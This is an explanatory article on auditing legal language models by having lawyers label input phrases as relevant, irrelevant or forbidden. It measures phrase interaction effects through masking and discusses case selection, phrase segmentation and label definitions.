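# Expert annotation of relevant and forbidden input phrases for auditing a model's reasoning

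## What the audit measures and what the experts' labels do in it

Expert annotation of input phrases is a method for auditing a language model's reasoning. Specialists in a field label the phrases in the model's input as relevant to the correct answer, irrelevant to it, or forbidden from influencing it. An auditor then measures which phrases moved the model towards its answer and compares the result with the labels. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits models that read the facts of a case and give a legal judgment, using labels from 16 legal experts and volunteers.

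The method addresses a weakness of ordinary testing, which measures a model's accuracy on cases with known verdicts. A model that works out who did what and a model that relies on an association between axes and assault charges will both get most cases right, so accuracy does not distinguish them. They differ on cases where one person swung the axe and someone else is on trial. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt about legal entailment, the task of deciding whether a legal text supports a given statement, because strong scores leave it unclear whether a model infers logically or relies on heuristics.

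Chen and colleagues add a practical argument. When a model is nearly always right, finding its errors means searching for rare cases, but an auditor can examine the grounds for every answer, including the correct ones. They compare this to the difference between outcome fairness and procedural fairness. A court that convicts the right person after an improper trial achieves outcome fairness but not procedural fairness.

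### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any claim about why a model gave an answer is an explanation, and it can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider good reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that the model never used.

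Jacovi and Goldberg propose keeping human judgement out of the measurement of faithfulness. Nobody can tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though every one would misrepresent how the model works. They also rule out human-provided correct answers as a test of faithfulness, because those answers reflect what people think the model *should* do.

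Despite its wording, that last rule allows an audit built on expert labels. In the legal audit, a calculation identifies the phrases that influenced the model, and the lawyers decide only whether those phrases were proper grounds for the verdict. The auditor wants their view of what the model should do. The calculation has to be faithful on its own, because agreement among lawyers cannot make it so.

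This division of labour matters most when the measurement and the labels conflict. The model may have relied on the wrong phrases, or the calculation may have misdescribed a model that relied on the right ones. In a 2026 paper on the European Court of Human Rights, whose title begins *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, the lawyers' disagreement does not settle whether the technique or the underlying classifier was at fault. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the measurement is faithful to the model, which is hard to get because nobody observes a model's decision process directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

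### Earlier uses of marked evidence

Marked evidence was first used in this field as a low-effort way to train better classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with movie reviews that each recommended a film or warned against it. They asked annotators to highlight the phrases that would persuade somebody to see the film or to stay away, and called these phrases rationales. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, typically with eight or nine rationales each. For each rationale, the team made a copy of the review without it, then trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the full training set, accuracy on the test reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The legal audit also removes phrases and checks how the model's confidence changes, but it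 does this with a model that has already been trained.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used human rationales to evaluate explanations. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. They note that overlap between an explanation and the human marks measures plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. To test faithfulness, they proposed deleting the words that the explanation names and measuring how far the model's probability for its answer falls, or keeping only those words and checking whether they suffice.

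Few of the people who made those marks were specialists. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that crowd workers highlighted the words for two of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues brought in medical doctors for one dataset, which consists of articles on clinical trials. The lack of specialists hardly matters for movie reviews, since anybody can tell praise from complaint, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether an argument before a fight bears on a charge of assault.

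The legal audit also required more of its annotators than highlighting does. Zaidan and colleagues told theirs not to go out of their way to mark everything, so an unmarked phrase in a review might be useless, or the annotator might have missed it. Chen and colleagues needed a label on every phrase under study. Highlighting also records only the phrases that support an answer, while the legal audit has a separate label for phrases that a model should keep out of its answer.

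### From masked text to interaction effects

The audit of a case begins with ten input phrases picked by two senior lawyers. An input phrase is a token (a word or a piece of one), a word or a short stretch of text that the auditor labels and masks as one unit. Chen and colleagues then mask these phrases in every combination, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the case. Each further phrase would double the number. To mask a phrase, they replace the embedding of each of its tokens, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, with a fixed baseline. The rest of the text, including names, stays unchanged.

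For each version they record how strongly the model favours the verdict that it gave on the full text. If the verdict consists of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$v(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the verdict, given the text and the tokens before it. Each term is a log-odds. A probability of 50% gives 0, 90% gives about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. The scale has no ceiling, so the difference between a confident model and a very confident one stays visible.

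Chen and colleagues measure interaction effects. An interaction effect is the amount that a set of one or more phrases, acting together, adds to or subtracts from the model's score for an answer. They give the example of a review that calls a movie "not bad", where scoring "not" and "bad" separately misses the meaning of the pair. Masking one phrase at a time and recording each drop in the score would be simpler, but it assumes that phrases contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that popular heat-map explanations rely on the same assumption, which they declined to endorse.

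They distinguish two types of interaction. An AND interaction contributes its effect only when every phrase in the set is present. For a set $S$, the effect is

$$I_S^{\text{AND}} = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(x_T)$$

Here $T$ runs through all the subsets of $S$, including the empty one, $x_T$ is the version of the case in which only the phrases in $T$ are unmasked, and $v_{\text{and}}$ is the portion of the score that the researchers assign to AND interactions. The alternating signs subtract whatever smaller groups of phrases already achieve. With two phrases, "chased" and "with an axe", the sum has four terms:

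$$I^{\text{AND}} = v_{\text{and}}(\text{both}) - v_{\text{and}}(\text{chased}) - v_{\text{and}}(\text{with an axe}) + v_{\text{and}}(\text{neither})$$

As an invented example, suppose $v_{\text{and}}$ is 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.3 with "chased" alone, 0.6 with "with an axe" alone and 1.2 with both. Alone, the phrases add 0.2 and 0.5, so if their effects were independent, the value with both would be 0.8. The extra 0.4 is the effect of the pair beyond what each phrase adds separately. For a set with one phrase, the formula reduces to the value with that phrase alone minus the value with none of the ten.

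An OR interaction contributes its effect as soon as any phrase in the set is present. It captures redundancy: "robbed" and "belongings" might each be enough to suggest robbery, so that deleting one changes little and deleting both changes a lot. The formula works from the full text downwards,

$$I_S^{\text{OR}} = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(x_{N \setminus T})$$

where $N$ is the set of all ten phrases and $N \setminus T$ is what remains of it after the removal of $T$. If $v_{\text{or}}$ stays at 1.0 when either phrase goes and falls to 0.2 when both go, the effect of the pair is $1.0 + 1.0 - 1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

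Chen and colleagues choose how to split the score between $v_{\text{and}}$ and $v_{\text{or}}$. They give each type half of the score in every masked version, plus or minus an adjustment, and tune the adjustments to make the sum of the absolute sizes of all the effects as small as possible. This is meant to find the simplest description that fits. The adjustments depend on all 1,024 versions together, so nobody can check a single AND effect by masking two phrases and reading off four scores.

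Added together, the effects exactly reproduce the model's score on every masked version. Chen and colleagues cite this match as evidence that the explanation is faithful, but it follows from algebra, because any quantity that depends on ten on-off switches can be decomposed this way, whatever produces it. Determining whether the interactions describe the model's own computation requires separate tests.

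Ten phrases yield 2,048 possible interactions, counting both types, and most have effects close to zero. Chen and colleagues discard those below a small threshold; when they checked how many interactions stood out, only about 0.5% did. The discarded interactions still add up to a substantial total strength. For one case on SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a model trained on English-language legal texts, the researchers report an average strength of 0.078 for the 50 strongest interactions and 0.005 for the rest. The 50 strongest therefore total 3.9, and the remaining 1,998 total about 10. Many of the weaker interactions may be noise that cancels out, but an audit restricted to the strongest ones covers only part of the total.

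### How the labels sort the effects

The lawyers' labels are first used at this step, to sort the surviving effects into reliable and unreliable ones. A relevant phrase bears directly on the correct answer. An irrelevant phrase does not, though it may describe the person or the setting. A forbidden phrase looks important but must not influence this answer. The usual example is an act by someone other than the defendant. Every phrase gets exactly one label. People can disagree about borderline phrases, and the sorting rules determine how much those disagreements matter.

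The whole effect of an AND interaction counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase, and as unreliable otherwise. An OR interaction fires when any one of its phrases is present, so Chen and colleagues divide its effect equally among the phrases and count the relevant phrases' share as reliable. If one of three phrases is relevant, a third of the effect is reliable.

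For pairs of phrases from a case in which Andy, the defendant, bit a man and somebody else used a shovel, the rules give these results:

| Pair of phrases | Labels | Reliable part of an AND effect | Reliable part of an OR effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bit", "slightly injured" | relevant, relevant | all | all |
| "bit", "morning" | relevant, irrelevant | all | half |
| "bit", "with a shovel" | relevant, forbidden | none | half |
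| "morning", "with a shovel" | irrelevant, forbidden | none | none |

The second and third rows show that when a lawyer changes a phrase's label from irrelevant to forbidden, only AND interactions that combine it with a relevant phrase are reclassified. These interactions count as reliable when the phrase is irrelevant and unreliable when it is forbidden. OR effects keep their classification, and the phrase's effect on its own is unreliable under both labels.

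The reliable ratio then summarises the case in one number. It is the share of total interaction strength that the experts' labels count as legitimate, where strength means the size of an effect regardless of its sign:

$$s_{\text{reliable}} = \frac{\sum_{S} |R_S^{\text{AND}}| + \sum_{S} |R_S^{\text{OR}}|}{\sum_{S} |I_S^{\text{AND}}| + \sum_{S} |I_S^{\text{OR}}|}$$

$R_S$ is the reliable part of the effect $I_S$, and the sums run over the interactions that passed the threshold. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the measured strength comes from combinations the lawyers accept. The ratio weighs interactions by strength, so a single strong effect can outweigh dozens of weak ones.

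### The case of Andy and Bob

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a case from CAIL2018, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases. Two defendants, Andy and Bob, tricked a man called Charlie, and a quarrel followed. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, but caused only slight injuries. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, which killed him. The models are asked to judge only Andy. SaulLM gives the answer "Assault", and BAI-Law-13B, a model trained on Chinese legal texts, gives "Intentional Injury". The researchers accept both verdicts as correct under the respective countries' laws, so an ordinary test would mark both answers correct.

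The lawyers labelled "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" as relevant, and "morning" and "had an argument" as irrelevant. For a verdict on Andy, "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" are forbidden because they belong to Bob's part of the story. The label depends on the question as well as the phrase, so "with a shovel" would be relevant in an audit of the verdict on Bob.

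SaulLM draws on the right facts. "Slightly injured" adds 0.47 to the score for "Assault", "bit" adds 0.33, and an OR interaction between the two adds another 0.10. All three effects are reliable. But "with a shovel", which describes Bob's action and not Andy's, adds 0.93, nearly three times as much as "bit". For a verdict of one token, an increase of 0.93 multiplies the odds by about 2.5. "Injuring", which also describes Bob's action, adds 0.19. "Death" lowers the score by 1.04, perhaps because a death usually leads to a more serious charge than assault. SaulLM's reliable ratio for the case is 41.5%.

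BAI-Law's figure is 44.5%, and its effects are similar but smaller. "Slightly injured" adds 0.33 and "bit" adds 0.17, while "death" subtracts 0.43. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised associations between words like "shovel" and certain verdicts, and do not identify which person did which act.

In SaulLM's case, the effects of "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" have different signs and add up to roughly 0.08, so these three single-phrase effects together hardly shift the score. The reliable ratio ignores the signs and uses the effects' strengths, which add up to 2.16. This is defensible, since a model that reaches the right score because two improper influences happen to offset each other will go wrong in a case with the shovel and no death. Still, a low reliable ratio does not show that improper phrases decided the verdict.

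SaulLM's reliable ratio of 41.5% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Four of the ten phrases are labeled relevant, so a model that ignored who did what, and whose score depended on ten single-phrase effects of equal strength, would have a ratio of 40%. This baseline is crude because interactions among several phrases have different odds of counting as reliable. Under the AND rule, only 14 of the 45 possible pairs would. Chen and colleagues give no such baseline, but anyone repeating the audit could compute one for each case from the labels alone. Without it, a ratio of 40% looks the same in a case with two relevant phrases as in a case with seven.

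### The main study and its claim

Chen and colleagues audited four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). SaulLM and BAI-Law are specialised for law, while Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are general-purpose. The cases came from five datasets. The European Court of Human Rights cases from the LexGLUE benchmark and the Learned Hand Crime set from LegalBench are in English, and CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN are in Chinese. The researchers drew 100 cases at random for each task. They ran the general-purpose models in both languages and each legal model in its own language.

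Their headline claim is that over half of the interactions represent unreasonable or even incorrect justifications for the verdict. The wording suggests a count of interactions, whereas the reliable ratio measures strength, so the claim is best read as "over half of the interaction strength". The averages behind it appear only as bars in a chart. Exact figures exist for the individual cases that the paper displays, nearly all of them from the two legal models:

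| Case | Possible distraction | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe and shovel | another person's acts | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Fist fight, victim dies later | another person's acts | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Theft, thief later stabbed | another person's acts | 63.7% | 31.9% |
| Fraud, promise to clear a criminal record | another person's acts | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| Single punch, victim in a coma | emotional wording | 76.9% | 77.0% |
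| Killing with a kitchen knife | emotional wording | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud on a victim who wants easy money | emotional wording | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft through a mobile phone | emotional wording | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| Street robbery | victim's occupation | 81.4–84.2% | 78.9–87.1% |
| Theft of a parcel | defendant's occupation | 57.3–63.7% | – |
| Fraud over a bank loan | defendant's occupation | 30.1–32.7% | – |
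| Blow with a wooden pickaxe | defendant's occupation | – | 40.1–41.3% |

The ratios range from 30.1% to 87.1%. In the first eight rows, eight of the sixteen values are below 50%, and neither model is consistently better. The cases are demonstrations, and the researchers added emotional phrases or occupations to the facts of some of them to see whether the model would use them, so the ratios are weak evidence about typical cases. They do show how much the result can vary between cases, which an average over 100 cases hides. With only a handful of cases, the conclusion could depend heavily on which ones were picked.

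In the street robbery case, the measure misses a clear failure. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home, and the model's task is to name their crime. SaulLM outputs "Robbery" when the text says Andy is a judge, lawyer or policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he is a volunteer or a programmer. The verdict therefore depends on the victim's job, yet SaulLM's reliable ratio for "Robbery" stays between 81.4% and 84.2%, among the best in the table. It is 84.2% for the policeman, where the output is "Robbery", and 82.9% for the programmer, where the output is "Not mentioned".

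The AND rule is part of the reason. One interaction joins the occupation to "a day's work" and "belongings". It adds 0.22 when the victim is a judge and 0.06 when he is a volunteer. The whole effect counts as reliable both times because "belongings" is relevant and the lawyers labelled the occupation irrelevant. If they had labelled the occupation forbidden, the whole effect would have counted as unreliable. Chen and colleagues found the bias by swapping the occupation and reading the individual effects, because the ratios alone would not have shown it.

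Chen and colleagues report two further patterns. The first is cancellation, the share of the total strength that disappears when positive and negative effects offset one another. They put it at more than roughly 60%, and their figures for 14 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset lie between 62.67% and 98.25%. The exception is SaulLM on the European human rights cases, at 29.97%. They take heavy cancellation as a sign of noise and ambiguity in the model's judgment. That reading is plausible for the shovel and the death, but a negative effect can also be sound, because a fact that counts against a charge should lower that charge's score.

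The second pattern is that interactions among only a few phrases account for most of the strength. The models seem to react to local cues, and Chen and colleagues say that this challenges the assumption that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. In the prompt they describe for the CAIL2018 cases, they ask for the charge in one word and end with "The specific charge is", so the model has to answer immediately. The audit therefore measures snap judgments, even for a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers.

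All four models are also well behind those of late 2026. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, August 2026) used OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to examine reasoning about human rights cases, and the ratios from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters do not show how a system of that class would score. Outsiders cannot easily measure this, because the masking procedure replaces embeddings inside the model. That requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest commercial models do not give to the public.

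## Choosing the cases and dividing them into phrases

Before the 16 annotators of the legal audit began labelling, other people chose the cases, shortened the texts and picked the ten phrases in each. These choices limit what the audit can detect.

### Which cases to include

Chen and colleagues had legal experts select straightforward cases to avoid ambiguity. They also avoided points on which national laws differ.

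The first principle makes the labels clear. If it is obvious who did what, the auditor can attribute an unreliable effect to the model and not to a doubtful label. Easy cases also raise agreement among the annotators, which makes that agreement less informative, and they provide no evidence about hard cases. Chen and colleagues say that they want to alert researchers to flaws, not to build a benchmark. Easy cases are enough for that, because a model that relies on another man's shovel in a simple case has a problem however it handles difficult ones.

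The model's reliable ratio could still be quite different on difficult cases. In *Entropy Jurisprudence*, Xiwei Chen tested whether six models carry out an explicit rule they had accepted, using four cases designed to strain the rule at its boundaries. Sometimes the models followed the rule, sometimes their prior leanings dominated, and sometimes the context changed the result. In a further 2,400 trials, cases at the midpoint of the scale were the hardest. The study did not measure how individual phrases influenced the models, but its results are a reason to include contested cases in an audit.

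The second principle lets an auditor use one case for two models. Chen and colleagues translated Chinese cases into English to compare SaulLM and BAI-Law on the same facts. Using shared cases rules out questions that depend on one country's law, but the chosen cases still involve some legal differences. In the case where the victim dies after a fist fight, one model answers "Manslaughter" and the other "Intentional Injury". Manslaughter requires a death, but intentional injury does not. "Died" raises one model's score by 2.05 and lowers the other's by 0.39, yet both effects count as reliable because the phrase has the same label for both verdicts. In another case the answers are "Theft" and "Robbery", which usually differ in whether the thief used force or threats.

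It is also unclear how widely the principles applied. Chen and colleagues describe 100 randomly selected samples per task in the main text, but write in the appendix that experts selected simple, uncontroversial cases. They do not reconcile the two statements. They may have drawn at random from a pool that experts had already screened, or the experts may have chosen only the cases shown in the paper. The main finding, that over half of the interaction strength is unreliable, would describe easy cases if the pool was screened and the datasets as a whole if it was not.

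To compare the two legal models, they explained only cases that the model had judged correctly. This excludes wrong answers and keeps the focus on right answers with wrong grounds. They also condensed the facts to essentials such as the time, place, people and events, and cut descriptive details with no bearing on the judgment. Some of those details might have swayed the model, so condensing probably raises the reliable ratio. The emotional wording and occupations they added to some cases probably lower it. The ratio for the original texts is therefore unknown.

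In *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues built REACT, a benchmark of 511 clinical notes and 86 Chinese criminal rulings in which experts marked the evidence. They removed wording that disclosed the diagnosis or verdict. Any audit should do this, because a model can otherwise copy the outcome from the text. Nearly all the published rulings ended in convictions, so a random sample would contain almost no cases in which the right answer is to acquit. The team therefore rewrote some of the rulings as acquittals.

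A random draw may also contain few forbidden phrases. The single-punch case and the street robbery have none, so neither can test whether a model confuses one person's acts with another's. Cases with several defendants can test this. Lyu, Hao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* that the defendants in such cases generally interact in complex ways, which methods designed for a single defendant handle badly. These cases suit an audit well because they are hard for the model, yet a lawyer annotating them can easily separate Andy's acts from Bob's.

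### How many phrases a case can have

Computing time limits the number of phrases, because $n$ phrases require $2^n$ masked versions of the case and yield up to $2^{n+1}$ interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to fine-tuning, reports that calculating all the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average. The times in the table are estimates based on an assumed 40 seconds for ten phrases, scaled in proportion to the number of masked versions. The last column is for 1,500 audits, the size of the main study, which audited two models on 500 cases each, a third on 300 and a fourth on 200.

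| Phrases | Masked versions | Possible interactions | Time per case | Time for 1,500 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 40 seconds | 17 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2.7 minutes | 2.8 days |
| 16 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 43 minutes | 44 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 11.4 hours | 1.9 years |

These times are rough, and running several machines in parallel would shorten them. Chen and colleagues say that 10 to 12 phrases are typically enough, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports that fewer than ten salient segments are often enough.

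That may hold for condensed texts, but it is doubtful for full court documents. The English version of the Andy and Bob case has 49 words. The rulings that Chen, Wang and colleagues collected average 5,059 tokens, and their annotators marked an average of 17.2 pieces of evidence in each. Ten phrases would be too few to cover that evidence, let alone the irrelevant and forbidden phrases, and seventeen would need 131,072 masked versions. A document's length also doesn't predict how many phrases it needs. Rulings on reputation and privacy were the shortest, averaging 2,362 tokens, but had 19.7 marked pieces each, while rulings on life and health averaged 6,892 tokens and 16.3 pieces.

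*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends two ways to reduce the number of units: leave uninformative words as a fixed background, or merge related words into phrases. The legal audit does both. A third option is to estimate the important interactions from a limited number of masked versions. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say that their method can handle about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. They also applied it to a closed model, GPT-4o mini. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 units, while the newer ProxySPEX needs about 2,000. If the saving carries over to legal texts, an audit of 100 phrases would need about twice as many runs as the exhaustive audit of ten.

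The auditor would have to accept estimated effects and check that the AND and OR rules can still sort them. Labeling would then become the main constraint, because the 16 lawyers would have to supply 1,600 labels per case instead of 160.

### Who picks the phrases

Two senior experts, each with more than ten years in practice, picked the ten phrases, looking for ones that were informative for the judgment. Chen and colleagues also made sure that masking all ten would substantially change the judgment.

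In the Andy and Bob case, the ten phrases cover 17 of the 49 words. The audit never masks the other 32, which include "deceived". If "deceived" by itself makes "Assault" more likely, that influence is already in the score when all ten phrases are masked, and it never enters the reliable ratio. The names also stay visible, so the effect of "with a shovel" includes any part that depends on the word "Bob". To measure that part separately, the auditor would have to make "Bob" a phrase.

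Picking phrases because they are informative partly defeats the purpose of the audit, since words that a lawyer would skip can improperly influence the model. In the street robbery, the victim is walking home after finishing "a day's work". When he is a lawyer, that phrase adds 0.62 to SaulLM's score for "Robbery", while "holding a knife" adds 0.41. All 16 annotators labelled "a day's work" irrelevant. If the two experts had left it out, the audit would have missed the largest improper effect in the case.

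Chen and colleagues do not report whether the two experts worked independently or how often they picked the same phrases, so readers cannot tell how much the reliable ratios would change with a different pair of experts.

They do suggest an automatic alternative, which is to first find the salient phrases with a standard attribution method, which scores the influence of individual words. This might have found "a day's work" without a lawyer's intuition. But it can miss phrases that matter only in combination, and it may select different phrases for different models, which makes the models harder to compare.

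### Where to cut the text

Thirteen annotators labelled "hit" forbidden in the Andy and Bob case and three labelled it relevant. All 16 labelled "with a shovel" and "injuring", from the same sentence, forbidden. A likely reason for the split is that "hit" alone doesn't identify who hit whom, and hitting someone is a typical assault. Chen and colleagues illustrate their annotation principles with longer units, such as "Charlie stabbed Bob with a knife" in a case where Andy is on trial. That unit names the person who acted, which leaves little doubt about the label.

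Masking the whole unit also reveals less about the model, because a change in the score could be due to the stabbing, the knife or Charlie's name. The claim that models memorise weapons alongside verdicts depends on "with a shovel" being a separate phrase.

Merging phrases can change the reliable ratio even when they all have the same label. Suppose an auditor merges a set of phrases $B$ into one unit and $v_{\text{and}}$ stays the same. The AND effect of the new unit is then the sum of all the AND effects inside it:

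$$I_{[B]}^{\text{AND}} = v_{\text{and}}(x_B) - v_{\text{and}}(x_\emptyset) = \sum_{T \subseteq B,\ T \neq \emptyset} I_T^{\text{AND}}$$

When phrases are merged into one unit, their positive and negative effects cancel. The phrases "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" contribute 2.16 to SaulLM's unreliable strength separately, but as one unit they would contribute about 0.08, plus or minus the effects of their combinations. Merging them would therefore raise the reliable ratio without any change in the model.

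Comparing ratios between cases requires dividing every case into phrases by the same rule, and the legal audit has no visible rule for this. "Causing" is a separate phrase in the single-punch case, part of "causing serious injuries" in the fist fight, and part of the unmasked background in the Andy and Bob case. In the single-punch case, all 16 annotators labelled it relevant, though it means little without the mention of a coma that follows.

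Expert datasets differ widely in the size of their units. Most phrases in the legal audit are one to three words long, while the labels in MedPAIR, a medical dataset, apply to whole sentences. In REACT, the unit depends on the reasoning it supports. For each disease or offence, Chen, Wang and colleagues used a graph that leads from an initial suspicion to a final decision and lists the premises for each step. Annotators extracted the parts of the record that supported each premise and explained why. This is a principled way to mark off evidence, but it provides no units for irrelevant or forbidden material because the annotators looked only for support.

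Chen and colleagues also allow units as long as a paragraph. If ten units covered an average REACT ruling, each would be about 506 tokens long. The ruling contains 17 pieces of evidence, so most units would probably include at least one, and annotators would have to label the whole unit relevant. They might agree easily, but the labels would do little to help find an improper influence.

Large units are more useful as a first step. The clinical notes in REACT have six parts, including family history and physical exam, so masking every combination of parts requires only 64 versions of a note. The auditor can use these versions to find the parts that matter and then divide those parts into phrases.

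The labelling screen can show short phrases in context. For example, it can display "hit" together with "Bob hit Charlie" so that the annotator knows who hit whom, while the calculation masks only "hit".

### A selection procedure

The steps below are for an audit of 100 cases. The numbers are suggestions and do not come from a published standard.

1. Draw cases at random from a named source, with quotas for acquittals and for cases involving several people. Remove wording that gives away the outcome, and keep a record of every other edit. If the audit tests added words, run the original text as well.

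2. Ask two lawyers who will not label phrases to mark each case independently as clear or contested. A case is contested if competent lawyers could defend different answers, or if the two lawyers mark it differently. Continue until there are 80 clear and 20 contested cases, and publish the number of cases rejected along with the reasons.

3. Report the clear and contested cases separately. For a contested case, give the reliable ratio under each defensible set of labels, because a single ratio would conceal the dispute. Within each group, separate the cases that the model got wrong from those it got right.

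4. Write the cutting rule before anyone opens a case. A workable rule is that a phrase is the shortest stretch that states one act, object, result or circumstance, and that linking words such as "causing" stay with the result. If the text states the same fact twice, mask both mentions together, since the model can otherwise read it from the one that remains.

5. Let the lawyers fill six or seven of the ten places. To fill the rest, mask every other candidate phrase once and take those that change the score most, which costs one model run per candidate. When comparing models, combine the strongest candidates from all of them into one list and use it for every model.

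6. Pick 20 cases at random, including some contested ones, and have a second pair of lawyers cut the text and choose phrases without seeing the first list. Label the new phrases and repeat the calculation. Divide the number of phrases on both lists by the number of distinct phrases on either, the same measure that Chen, Wang and colleagues use to compare a model's evidence with the experts'. Two lists of ten that share seven phrases have an overlap of 7/13, or 54%. Report the change in each case's reliable ratio too. If a new segmentation moves the ratios by more than the models differ from one another, the audit cannot rank the models.

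## Defining relevant, irrelevant and forbidden

After the lawyers divide a case into phrases, the annotators need definitions that any two of them would apply the same way. The wording Chen and colleagues gave their annotators leaves gaps.

Under these definitions, a phrase is relevant if it is closely related to the judgment or directly contributes to it, and irrelevant if it describes the defendant but does not directly contribute. A quarrel is closely related to an assault but does not directly contribute to the verdict, so it could count as relevant or irrelevant. "Dark" and "Wednesday" describe the setting, not the defendant, so strictly they fit none of the three categories, although all 16 annotators marked them irrelevant. Forbidden phrases are "usually sensitive yet misleading", which leaves each annotator to decide what is sensitive. Lawyers can rely on shared habits to resolve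 such ambiguities in easy cases, but those habits are unreliable in contested cases or when annotators come from different legal systems.

### Fixing the question

A phrase's label depends on the question, so the annotation sheet has to specify whose conduct is being judged. When the question changes from judging Andy to judging Bob, "with a shovel" becomes relevant and "slightly injured" becomes forbidden.

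This reversal assumes that the two men acted separately. In the text, they deceived Charlie together and then both attacked him. If they had agreed to attack him, many legal systems would hold Andy responsible for at least part of what Bob did. English law recognises this in homicide cases, where the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* refers to a person who "kills or is a party to the killing of another". A definition of forbidden therefore needs an exception for acts that the law attributes to the person being judged, and the facts should make clear whether the exception applies.

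Annotators need similar care with acts by the victim. In the legal audit's fist-fight case, Bob fights back, "inflicting minor injuries on Andy", and Chen and colleagues treat that phrase as forbidden in a judgment of Andy. This is reasonable because Andy had already beaten Bob. If Bob had struck first, the same words could support Andy's claim of self-defence, and a lawyer would want the model to use them.

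The sheet should also name the main alternatives to the answer whose score the auditor will measure, along with that answer. "Slightly injured" helps distinguish assault from homicide but does little to distinguish assault from robbery. Two annotators with different alternatives in mind could therefore label the phrase differently without disagreeing about the law.

### The direct-reason test

Chen and colleagues count a phrase as relevant if it is a direct reason for the judgment. In their example, Andy stabs Bob during a conflict on the street on June 1, Bob dies, and the model answers "murder". The stabbing and the death are relevant, while the date, the street and the conflict are irrelevant. They accept that the conflict may have influenced Andy's behaviour, but argue that the stabbing is what directly contributes to the verdict.

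In practice, the test keeps the act and its result and drops whatever led up to them. It is quick and works well for "morning", but less well when the offence depends on how or why somebody acted.

Fraud is one such offence, since a fraudster obtains money by deceiving the victim. The audit includes three fraud cases, and the effects in the paper's figures reveal how the annotators labelled the deception in each:

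| Case | Phrase that describes the deception | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to clear a criminal record | "falsely claimed" | relevant |
| Bank loan | "by falsely promising" | irrelevant |
| Victim who wants easy money | "false information" | irrelevant |

The annotators may have thought that "tricked" and "defraud", which appear in the second and third cases, already covered the deception. But the definition makes no exception for facts that another phrase also expresses. In the two versions of the bank loan case, "by falsely promising" adds 0.84 and 0.60 to SaulLM's score for "Fraud", and both effects count as unreliable. The reliable ratios for this case are among the lowest the researchers display, partly because of a label that many lawyers would dispute.

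### Provocation

Homicide exposes a more serious weakness. The US federal statute, in govinfo's *§ 1112. Manslaughter*, defines an unlawful killing without malice as voluntary manslaughter if it happens "upon a sudden quarrel or heat of passion". The Ninth Circuit's *16.3 Manslaughter—Voluntary (18 U.S.C. § 1112)*, a model jury instruction written for federal courts in the western United States, requires that adequate provocation caused the quarrel or passion.

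In England and Wales, provocation used to reduce murder to manslaughter if the jury thought it enough to make a reasonable person do as the defendant did. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* replaced provocation with the defence of loss of control. The defendant must have lost self-control because of a qualifying trigger, which the Act limits to a fear of serious violence, certain things said or done, or a combination of the two. The defence also requires that a person of the defendant's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way. The defence was still in the Act as of 13 February 2026.

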